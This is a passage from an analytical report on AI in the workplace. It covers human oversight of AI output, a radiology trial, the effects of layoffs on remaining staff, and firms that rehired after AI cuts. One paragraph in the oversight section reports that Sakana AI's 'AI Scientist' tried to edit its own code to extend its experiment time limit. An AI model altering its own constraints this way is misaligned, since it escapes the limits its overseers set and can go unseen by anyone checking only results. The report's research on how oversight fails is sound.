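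The 88% is a share of changes, so it doesn't measure how much human time the laboratory needs. A change counts the same whether a developer types one line of guidance or rewrites half the code. The figure could therefore stay at 88% even if the human time per change fell a lot.

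## How well human overseers catch AI errors

Checking AI output helps only if the overseer finds the errors. Operators of automated plants and aircraft have much the same job, and long before generative AI, psychologists doubted that people could do it.

### Why reliable machines are hard to watch

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then depend on a person to notice when the machine fails. That person has to stay alert while almost nothing happens, which even motivated people can't do for much longer than half an hour, and has to step in using skills they rarely practise. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents. As a system becomes more capable, its operators practise less and know less about what is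 going on, so they are least prepared when their help is most needed.

Bainbridge also pointed out that the problem can stay hidden for years. The first people to monitor an automated plant have the skills because they used to run it by hand, but their successors never learn them. A firm that keeps its most experienced staff as overseers may therefore catch errors well at first but less well later, the reverse of the productivity J-curve.

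Rare errors are harder to spot than common ones. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a target object. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Overseers may therefore catch a smaller share of an AI's errors as it improves and its errors become rarer.

People also tend to defer to a machine that is usually right. Mitchell and colleagues note that someone who sees the AI's answer before forming their own is more likely to agree with it. Agents that keep asking for permission cause "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a summary of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. Recruiters with high-quality AI became careless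 and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

Loss of skill is harder to measure because it takes time. Some of the clearest figures come from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths during the procedure. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres began using it for other patients. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% after it. Something else may have changed between the two periods, so the drop is only suggestive evidence that using AI weakened the doctors' skills. But these doctors were still examining patients themselves, and an overseer who only approves AI output gets even less practice.

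*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, lists four conditions for overseeing an agent well. Overseers must know what the agent can and can't do and see what it is doing, because otherwise they can't tell when to pause it. They must also have real control over it and be able to step in before a small mistake spreads.

One of the report's examples is The AI Scientist, an agent Sakana AI built in 2024 to run research experiments. When experiments exceeded their time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who checked only the final results might never have noticed this attempt.

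Passi helped write both of these 2026 papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They offer explanations for why oversight fails, but neither measures what share of an agent's errors people catch.

### When adding a person makes the result worse

Experiments can show what an overseer contributes by testing the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It converted their 370 results to standard deviations to compare different kinds of task.

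| What the person and AI together were compared with | Average difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two alone, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of the two alone, in creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The better of the two alone, where that was the AI | −0.54 |
| The better of the two alone, where that was the person | +0.46 |

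People working with AI did better than people working alone, but on average the combination did worse than the more accurate of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, such as writing or making images, the combination did slightly better, but that gain could be due to chance.

In one study, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When it was identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%.

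An overseer makes results worse by overruling the AI when it is right. If the AI gets a share p of items wrong, the overseer correctly repairs a share D of those errors, and the overseer spoils a share F of the right answers, accuracy improves only if

p × D > (1 − p) × F

Suppose the overseer corrects half of the AI's errors but also changes some right answers to wrong ones. If the AI gets 10% of items wrong, the overseer can change up to 5.6% of the right answers before adding more errors than they remove. If the AI gets 1% wrong, the limit is 0.5%. The cost formula for checked work should include these added errors as well as the missed ones.

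Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. This is a problem for firms that replace workers with AI, because overseers help most on tasks where people are still better than the AI, while firms have most reason to use AI on tasks where it is better than people.

In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as an approver does. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task. Average accuracy also gives every error the same weight, so it undervalues an overseer who introduces four minor errors but prevents one disastrous one.

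Most of the AI in these earlier studies was not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, published in October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read newer studies of generative AI. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Results were better where people and AI did different parts of the work, but those studies may have differed in other ways too. The team included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so few probably tested the best models of late 2026.

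### Why accurate predictions didn't help radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) looked for the reasons behind such losses. In the study, 227 professional radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw the AI's estimate of how likely each condition was, the patient's clinical history, or both. Five senior chest radiologists set the standard for a correct diagnosis.

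The AI, a 2019 model that used only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average and made them about 4% slower. Seeing patients' clinical histories, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

The radiologists' estimates moved closer to the AI's predictions. This made the estimates more accurate when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

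Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made two reasoning mistakes, one of which was giving the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment. If a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of a condition, and the AI provides independent evidence that should multiply the odds by ten, the correct new estimate is 71%. With the weights estimated from the experiment, the radiologist would say 35%.

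The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, even though it came from the same X-ray they were looking at. A radiologist who has already considered a faint shadow shouldn't become much more worried because the AI flagged it too. When the AI put the chance of a condition between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although correct reasoning would have lowered them.

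Overseers can trust AI too much in one job, which is called automation bias, and too little in another. Telling them all to be more sceptical could therefore make some of them worse at overseeing it.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A person who correctly combined the AI's assessment with their own would have been more accurate than 86% of them. The radiologists therefore had useful knowledge that the AI lacked, but they combined it poorly with the AI's assessments. Unless training can correct this, Agarwal and colleagues recommend giving most cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. The radiologists had only a short introduction to the AI, so longer experience with feedback might help.

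### What it costs to keep people checking

An overseer who can catch AI errors may still decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school call the resulting problem the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose checking an item costs the overseer $1 worth of effort and always reveals an error if there is one. The firm can't see how hard the overseer works, so it pays a bonus for each item that turns out to be correct. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, an overseer who approves everything still earns the bonus on 90% of items. Checking raises that to 100%. The extra 10% is worth $1 only if the bonus is at least $10. In general, the bonus must be at least

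cost of effort per item / AI's error rate

At an error rate of 1%, the bonus has to be $100. Since a checked item is always correct in this example, the firm would pay the bonus on every item, spending $100 each time to get $1 worth of effort.

A $100 fine for each missed error would create the same incentive much more cheaply, but few workers would accept fines that large. Blame can work like a fine, which gives a firm another reason to make the overseer what Doctorow calls an accountability sink. But blame encourages checking only if the overseer has time to check.

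A firm facing this problem may be right to delay adopting better AI, use the AI without an overseer, or choose less reliable AI that keeps people engaged, according to Knowledge at Wharton, Wharton's online magazine. The magazine recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors.

Workers can check carelessly even when they aren't bored or biased, because a missed error may cost them much less than it costs the firm. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who weigh the effort of checking against their personal loss from an error. Suppose a missed error costs the firm $1,000 but the worker only $30. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, a perfect check is worth $20 to the firm but only 60 cents to the worker, who won't spend $1 worth of effort on it. In this model, a small difference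 in checking skill can switch a worker from doing the task by hand to letting the AI do it.

More elaborate bonuses don't solve the problem if they depend only on whether the finished work is correct. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any such scheme, the pay needed to sustain overseers' effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

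Their solution is for the firm to plant errors and pay overseers for catching them. If 5% of items contain a planted error and the bonus for catching one is $20, checking earns the overseer an average of $1 per item, however rarely the AI makes mistakes. The firm also pays about $1 per item instead of $100.

A firm can plant errors by altering the AI's output, which is easy but may make the errors look artificial. It can also reuse real mistakes that people corrected earlier, which are convincing but limited in number. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags.

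Planting errors also makes errors more common, which should help overseers notice them, and lets the firm measure the detection rate, because it knows where the planted errors are. The drawback is that overseers spend some of their time on items that produce nothing new, one in 20 if the rate is 5%.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on survey and protein data, but they simulated the workers using a formula for how much effort they would make. The result shows that the incentives work for people who behave as the model assumes. Real overseers may respond less, and a bonus cannot help those who lack the knowledge to recognise an error.

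### Giving people the cases where they can help

A firm can also avoid the problem by asking people to check only some of the AI's work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested how well an AI and human raters could judge whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of about five human raters per sentence.

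But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, human raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the raters' answers for those sentences and the AI's answers for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the raters could see the search results and quotations the AI had found. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. As the raters gained practice, even the search results stopped helping.

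The best evidence that specialists and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women either to this method or to one in which AI sorted the images.

In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, roughly the riskiest tenth.

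| | With AI | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened. They found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings, compared with 2.4 without AI. The false alarm rate was almost the same.

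Some cancers found by screening might never have caused harm, so finding more of them doesn't prove that screening has improved. A better test is how many cancers doctors diagnose in the two years after a woman's screening found nothing. In the final results, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), this rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

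That 12% reduction could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. But the trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. Many Swedish regions have started using the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

Several features of the trial address problems that overseers face elsewhere. The AI directed the second radiologist to the images most likely to show cancer. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but they read each image before turning on the AI's marks, which made it harder to simply follow the marks. They also kept the final decision and could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. The researchers checked the diagnoses against a cancer registry and patient records.

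The trial is also very different from the hospital in Doctorow's example, where the remaining radiologists have to read much faster. MASAI saved time mainly by removing most second readings, and a radiologist still read every image. Few offices pay two people to do every task independently, so most have no second reading to remove. The trial didn't test dismissals, and Sweden is short of breast radiologists.

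MASAI also can't show how using AI affects radiologists' skill in the long run, because the radiologists kept practising without it. They rolled a die before each session to decide whether to use AI. The trial shows that one radiologist with AI can replace two without it, but not how much that radiologist adds to the AI, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone.

### When an overseer is worth the cost

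Overseers add value when they know something the AI doesn't, such as a patient's history, or when they are better than the AI at the cases they review. If the AI is better and has the same information, a person who reviews everything is likely to add cost and may lower accuracy. Both situations can occur within one process at the same firm, so it matters a great deal which cases are sent to a person.

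Suppose an AI gets 50 of 1,000 items wrong, and each check costs $10. An overseer who checks every item corrects 20 errors but changes 10 right answers to wrong ones, so the firm spends $10,000 to remove a net 10 errors, or $1,000 each. If the overseer instead checks only the 200 items where the AI is least confident, corrects 15 errors and introduces two, the firm spends $2,000 to remove a net 13 errors, or about $154 each. These numbers are invented, but a firm can find its own by testing the AI with and without an overseer on work for which the firm already has the right answers.

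Overseers also need enough time and authority to act on what they find. Passi and Singh recommend that firms assign oversight only to people who have both, along with training and expertise in the subject.

A sample of 1,000 items may not contain a rare disaster, so a firm that keeps overseers mainly to prevent such disasters should plant realistic examples to test whether the overseers would notice them.

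## What job cuts do to the people who stay

A firm that replaces part of its staff with AI depends on the remaining employees to use it well and catch its mistakes. They have just seen colleagues lose their jobs to the same software, so they may be reluctant to help it succeed.

### Fear of being next

Mark Ma, a professor of business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks this is an important reason why AI has disappointed many firms. In *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), he calls layoffs in the name of AI "self-defeating".

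The team analysed millions of reviews from Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers. It combined them with financial reports and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by American public companies over five years. Its tracker covers more than 3,200 firms, according to Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*. The main findings were:

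- Employees' comments about AI were much more negative than their reviews as a whole, and job security was the most negative topic.
- Sentiment towards AI fell sharply when companies announced layoffs due to AI.
- Firms whose employees felt better about AI had higher productivity.
- Managers sounded consistently optimistic about AI in about 10,000 earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, but their optimism had no significant relation to productivity.

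Ma's argument rests on two claims, that layoffs make employees more hostile to AI and that this hostility lowers productivity. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good because the team looked at how sentiment changed when companies announced layoffs. Employees were also turning against AI in general. The positive share of AI-related reviews fell from 81% in 2019 to 43% in 2026, according to HCAMag's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative*. But a gradual trend wouldn't explain a sharp drop in sentiment when a company announces layoffs.

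The second link is only a correlation, and cause and effect could run the other way. If a firm's AI tools work badly, employees will complain about them and productivity will disappoint, even if nobody fears for their job. Some reviewers complained about poor training or doubted that AI improved productivity, so the sentiment score partly measures how well the AI was working. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) reports a separate analysis of Glassdoor reviews, which found employees most negative about AI where leaders' ambitions exceeded what the company had done. This suggests a cause of low morale other than layoffs.

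The finding about managers is weaker than it looks, because executives nearly always sound upbeat when they talk to investors, and a measure that hardly varies can't explain much. Ma also found that share prices barely moved, on average, when companies announced AI layoffs, and takes this as a sign of hidden costs. But prices would also stay flat if investors had expected the layoffs.

Morale can also suffer at firms that cut no jobs. The average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026, *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*). The firms most exposed to generative AI have less hiring, more worry about job security and worse ratings for their chief executives, according to a summary of Wei Cai's research at Columbia Business School.

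### What earlier layoffs did

An experiment unrelated to AI provides better evidence that layoffs themselves reduce effort. In a study published in 2020, Matthias Heinz and colleagues hired people to work two shifts in a call centre and dismissed some of them between the shifts. Those who stayed were 12% less productive in the second shift than workers in comparison groups without layoffs. The researchers suspected that the remaining workers were reacting to what they saw as unfair treatment.

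If a firm kept 60 of its 100 workers and each did 12% less, it would lose the work of about seven more people, and the AI would have to make up for 47 workers instead of 40. But a two-shift job is very different from a career, and the workers' effort might have recovered within weeks if the job had lasted longer.

Some job insecurity may even make people work harder. In a 1992 study of layoff survivors, Joel Brockner and colleagues found that effort was highest among people who felt moderately insecure. People who felt safe had less reason to work hard, and those who expected to lose their jobs saw little point in trying.

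Research on whole companies is similarly mixed. Martin Baily, Eric Bartelsman and John Haltiwanger found in 1996 that many American factories had raised productivity while cutting jobs. But factories that raised productivity while adding jobs contributed almost as much to overall productivity growth in the 1980s. James Guthrie and Deepak Datta found in 2008 that downsizing tended to reduce later profits, especially in growing industries and those that spent heavily on research. Block, which is in such an industry, is an exception so far, because its profit before restructuring and legal charges rose after its cuts.

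Firms often cut jobs because they are already in trouble, so it is hard to separate the effects of the cuts from those of the trouble. The workers who stayed after the older cuts also had to do the work without AI. Low morale may do more damage when the workers who stay are overseers, because careless checking is harder to notice than a fall in the number of calls handled.

### More work for each person

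Whether the remaining employees have to work longer depends on how much human time the AI saves. If output stays the same, each person's hours change by a factor of

(1 − share of human time saved) / (1 − share of staff cut)

If AI saves 40% of the human time and the firm cuts 40% of the staff, the working week stays the same for those who remain. With the same cuts, if AI saves only 30%, a 40-hour week becomes almost 47 hours, and if it saves 20%, the week becomes 53 hours. Firms that cut staff in anticipation of AI have to guess how much time it will save.

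The remaining staff can also keep their hours down by checking less. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a simple formula for the share of AI output that a firm manages to check:

share checked by software + share that needs a person × (overseers' capacity / human checking needed)

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives an example in which software checks 20% of the output and overseers have time to check half of the rest, so the firm checks 60% in total. That share falls to 40% if the AI doubles its output or the firm dismisses half of its overseers.

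In practice, people may look at everything but less carefully. Gan studied reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference. The number of papers has grown since 2021, and each still gets about four reviews. But the reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers say they are less confident in them. Gan's data can't show that the growing number of papers caused this, but a manager who counted only completed reviews would have missed the change.

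Directing AI can itself be tiring. For *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), Bedard, Kropp and colleagues surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies for the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group. They define "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools more than one's mind can handle. Among workers who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026).

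Checking AI's work made the strain worse. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that workers who had to oversee AI closely put in 14% more mental effort and reported 19% more information overload. Workers said they were more productive with up to three AI tools, but those with four or more reported much lower productivity. People with "brain fry" also reported 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones, according to *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business* (UNLEASH, 2026).

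All of these figures are self-reported and come from one survey. It asked whether people had *ever* felt this way, so a single episode was enough for a yes. People with demanding jobs may also use more AI tools and be tired for other reasons. Of those with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the others. If brain fry causes the whole difference, it adds only about one person who intends to leave for every 100 who use AI.

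The figure could be higher among overseers at a firm that has cut staff. BCG found the greatest risk among people who used several tools or supervised several agents, and many of them were known as high performers, the people a firm would want to keep. ITPro reported that the rate varied by job, from 26% in marketing to about 9% among managers and leaders, so the people who decide on job cuts are among the least likely to have felt the strain.

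The BCG study also found that using AI for routine tasks reduced the strain, as did training and support from managers. Gabriella Kellerman, one of the researchers, told UNLEASH that people with brain fry did not have burnout, which is emotional and physical exhaustion from work, and that AI often reduced burnout. Brain fry was also less common where teams used AI together. A firm that dismisses half of a team may lose some of this protection.

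Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with 200 employees for eight months and saw how the extra work builds up. Ye observed people at work, attended meetings and did more than 40 interviews. The company offered everyone AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them, according to ITPro.

Employees used the time AI saved to do more work. In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school, Ye said people took on tasks that would once have been someone else's. They sent prompts to the AI at lunch and in the evening, and some kept several agents running during meetings. This felt exciting at the time, but some later said they felt busier and less able to switch off. Ye warned that extra effort can gradually become expected.

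The study covers one company, has no comparison group, and is still in progress. Ye described people who chose to do extra work, whereas in a firm that has cut jobs, the extra work is what departed colleagues used to do. Still, the study shows why firms should measure output per hour as well as per person.

Overseers who do too little may lose interest instead. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes an experiment in which some participants copied and pasted answers from an AI. When they went back to writing for themselves, their satisfaction with the results fell by 21%. Something similar could happen to an overseer who approves AI drafts all day and has to take over when one goes wrong.

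### Where the next overseers come from

Today's overseers mostly learned to judge work by doing it. When a junior analyst makes a mistake in a spreadsheet, a senior colleague points it out. After a few hundred spreadsheets, the analyst can tell at a glance when a total looks wrong. If AI builds the spreadsheets, the firm saves the junior's wages but loses the training that came with the work.

Catalini and colleagues expect more work to become too expensive to check, partly because few juniors replace the experienced people who retire. They call this lack of replacements the Missing Junior Loop. They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which senior staff turn what they know into training data for the AI that will replace them. Both ideas are predictions rather than measured effects.

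Gan's version shows why the problem would take so long to appear:

overseers next year = overseers this year × (1 − share who leave) + juniors hired L years ago × share who become overseers

Here L is the number of years it takes a junior to become an overseer. Suppose an industry has 100 overseers, 3.3% leave each year (the rate in one of Gan's scenarios), and training takes ten years (L = 10). If firms halve their hiring of juniors today, the industry will still have 100 overseers in ten years. The number will fall to about 86 after 20 years and 76 after 30, and eventually settle at 50.

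The firms save on wages immediately, but the shortage comes long after the managers who made the decision have moved on. Each firm can also hope to hire experienced people its competitors have trained, which works only while some competitors keep training them. Gan says too little time has passed for anyone to have tested the prediction of a later shortage.

### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

The evidence closest to the question comes from Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger. According to Gan's summary, they used the career histories of about 65 million American workers to compare firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to build generative AI into its work. Within six quarters of early 2023, junior employment at adopters had fallen about 9% relative to other firms, mainly because adopters hired fewer people. Senior employment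 showed no such change.

Payroll data show a similar pattern across occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI was 19% lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed jobs. Employment had fallen about 11% in the exposed jobs since November 2022 and grown about 10% in the less exposed ones (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

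AI may not be the main cause. Most jobs exposed to AI can also be done from home. Gan reports that when Lambert and Schindler accounted for both AI exposure and remote work, the apparent effect of AI on hiring shrank sharply and often disappeared, while the effect of remote work remained. This objection is strongest against comparisons of occupations, but it could also apply to Hosseini and Lichtinger's result if the firms that adopted AI had more remote workers.

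By contrast, the University of Maryland's *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026) describes an analysis of 155 million American job advertisements that found no evidence of falling demand for new graduates. Payroll records are better evidence of who has a job, though, because an advertisement doesn't always lead to a hire. Together, these studies make it likely that some firms adopting AI hire fewer juniors, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

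A survey experiment from November suggests that junior jobs made up of standardised tasks are more at risk from AI than those made up of complex tasks. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine that they needed more staff for a long time. They randomly assigned each manager either standardised entry-level tasks or complex ones that required judgement and knowledge of the context. On a five-point scale, managers given the complex tasks were 0.54 points less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior than those given the standardised tasks. They also rated human oversight as more important, but only by 0.15 points.

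Managers would therefore first give AI the simple tasks that beginners usually start on. Rost and Stephany cite research on software jobs showing that after ChatGPT's release, the remaining junior vacancies asked for more experience and problem-solving. A beginner may struggle to get such a job without having held a simpler one first.

Before the experiment, the managers also said they expected AI to reduce their hiring of both junior and experienced people over the next two years, with the larger drop among juniors. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would hire more experienced people to work with AI. The managers were answering about the future and an imaginary vacancy, so actual hiring could differ. But their answers give little sign that firms plan to recruit the experienced overseers they may need.

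### Could overseers learn another way?

Catalini and colleagues think AI could also provide the missing training. In what they call synthetic practice, learners would work through realistic cases created by AI and become experts sooner. Airlines already use simulators to train pilots for events they might never meet in ordinary flying, such as an engine failure. Synthetic practice should work best where the right answer is known, and less well for decisions such as investing in a start-up. Firms would also have to pay for the practice, whereas juniors' ordinary work helped cover the cost of their training.

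People may also learn faster on the job with AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer service agents who received suggestions from an AI. New agents gained the most. Agents who had used the AI still did better during outages, when the suggestions weren't available, so they had apparently learned from it.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave high school students in Turkey an AI chatbot for maths practice. The students solved more practice problems, but in a later exam without the chatbot they scored 17% lower than students who had never used it. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed most of the harm. An overseer who learns by approving finished drafts is more like the students who received answers, so firms may need to have beginners try some of the work themselves before seeing the AI's version.

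AI might also improve so much that the shortage of overseers never matters. In the earlier example, the number of overseers doesn't start to fall for ten years, while AI models improve within months. If the models no longer need human checking by then, firms will have trained people for jobs that don't exist. Gan assumes that people will always do some of the checking, because firms can't fully hand over legal responsibility or certification. That may be true for doctors and auditors, but laws can change.

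A firm that stops training juniors and later needs them has to wait years while new ones are trained, or outbid its competitors for the experts who remain. If it keeps training juniors and never needs them, it loses a few years of wages, minus the value of the work they did. Training a few juniors is therefore a fairly cheap way to insure against a shortage of experts, at least for a firm that expects to be around in ten years.

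## Companies that cut staff for AI and hired people again

Some employers found they had kept too few people and had to hire again. Klarna, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Ford are the best-known examples, although Klarna and Ford kept most of their AI. Salesforce and IBM largely kept their automation, and moved staff or hired in other departments.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, stopped hiring and let its workforce shrink as people left. The number of employees fell from 5,000 to 3,800 in about a year, according to Finextra, and the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, wanted to reach 2,000.

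In early 2024 Klarna introduced a customer service chatbot. Customer Experience Dive reported that it handled more than 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, and resolved them in under two minutes on average. Klarna said this was the work of 700 full-time agents, according to Fortune (2024). The figure measures workload, and Klarna didn't dismiss 700 of its own employees. It also suggests that the work was simple, because 700 people working 160 hours a month would have just under three minutes for each chat, unless they handled several at once.

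In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had put too much weight on cost and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna's published figures had instead shown an 82% improvement in response times and a 25% drop in repeat issues. But an average over millions of simple chats can improve while the few customers with a serious dispute get worse service.

Klarna then began recruiting people to answer customers from home. Siemiatkowski hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna used through outside companies, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Much of the planned hiring would therefore have replaced outsourced agents rather than the AI. The chatbot still handled two-thirds of enquiries, and Klarna was still not replacing employees who left other parts of the company.

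By the third quarter of 2025, Klarna said its chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the supposed reversal. *‘AI rebounding’* (Hong, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had directly hired a "small number" of skilled people and needed human agents for complex and sensitive cases. Klarna's revenue grew 12% in the third quarter of 2026 and its net loss shrank. Retail-News' *Payment* (2026) attributes these results to higher payment volumes and slower growth in transaction costs, so they are little evidence of the chatbot's effect.

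### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest, announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot that answers phone calls. The bank said it was automating simple queries, according to Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025).

The bank also said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising and that the bank had to offer overtime and have team leaders answer phones, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

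Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week looks too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. Assuming a 37.5-hour week, each call would have to take about 50 minutes to fill 45 people's time. At ten minutes a call, the bot would have done the work of about nine people. But it may also have shortened the calls it passed on, or the bank may have had other reasons for the cut.

In August the bank reversed its decision and apologised. Human Resources Director's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quotes the bank as saying that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". That statement does not settle who was right about the calls. The 45 employees could stay, move to another job in the bank or leave, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. Because the bank changed its mind within weeks,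 it could still keep people who knew the work. The reversal covered only those 45 jobs, not the bank's later plans for AI.

### Ford

It isn't clear that Ford dismissed experienced engineers because of AI, though its case is often described as one of inspectors who lost their jobs to AI and then got them back. In the company's account, reported by The Next Web (2026), the engineers left before their knowledge had been added to the automated tools. Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, was vague about why they left.

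Poon said Ford had mistakenly thought that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. Without the engineers' judgment, the tools amplified weak inputs instead of catching design flaws. By mid-2024, recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year, according to *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026).

Quartz (2026) reported that Ford added 350 veteran engineers over three years, so it began adding them well before the story made headlines in June 2026. Some were former employees, some came from suppliers, and others were already at Ford. In a statement included in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, Ford described the additions as "internal promotions or new talent". The engineers run mandatory weekly design reviews, train junior staff and reprogram the AI tools, so part of their job is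 overseeing AI.

Ford also kept the AI. More than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants check details such as hose and electrical connections, and alert a worker when something looks wrong. In October 2026 a spokesperson told the Associated Press that AI was an important part of Ford's quality gains, according to Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants…*

In 2026 Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new-car quality. The engineers probably helped, but Ford had also put engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality under one leader in 2023. The survey covers only the first 90 days of ownership, so it misses parts that fail after three years. Ford still expected more than $1 billion in warranty and material costs in 2026, and its chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, couldn't say when the number of recalls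 would start to fall.

### Salesforce and IBM

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, reduced its support staff from 9,000 to 5,000. The professional association SHRM reported in September 2025 that AI agents were handling half of customer interactions and that support costs had fallen 17% since early that year. Chief executive Marc Benioff said customers rated the AI's help about as highly as help from people.

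If the number of interactions stayed the same, Salesforce handled 80% more per support worker but only about 20% more per dollar. Timing may explain part of the gap, since savings come gradually as people leave. The AI also costs money to run, and the people who remain may be better paid than those who left.

Salesforce told CNBC that it no longer needed to replace support engineers who left, and that it had moved hundreds of employees into sales, professional services and other work with customers. Those transfers explain only some of the reduction of 4,000.

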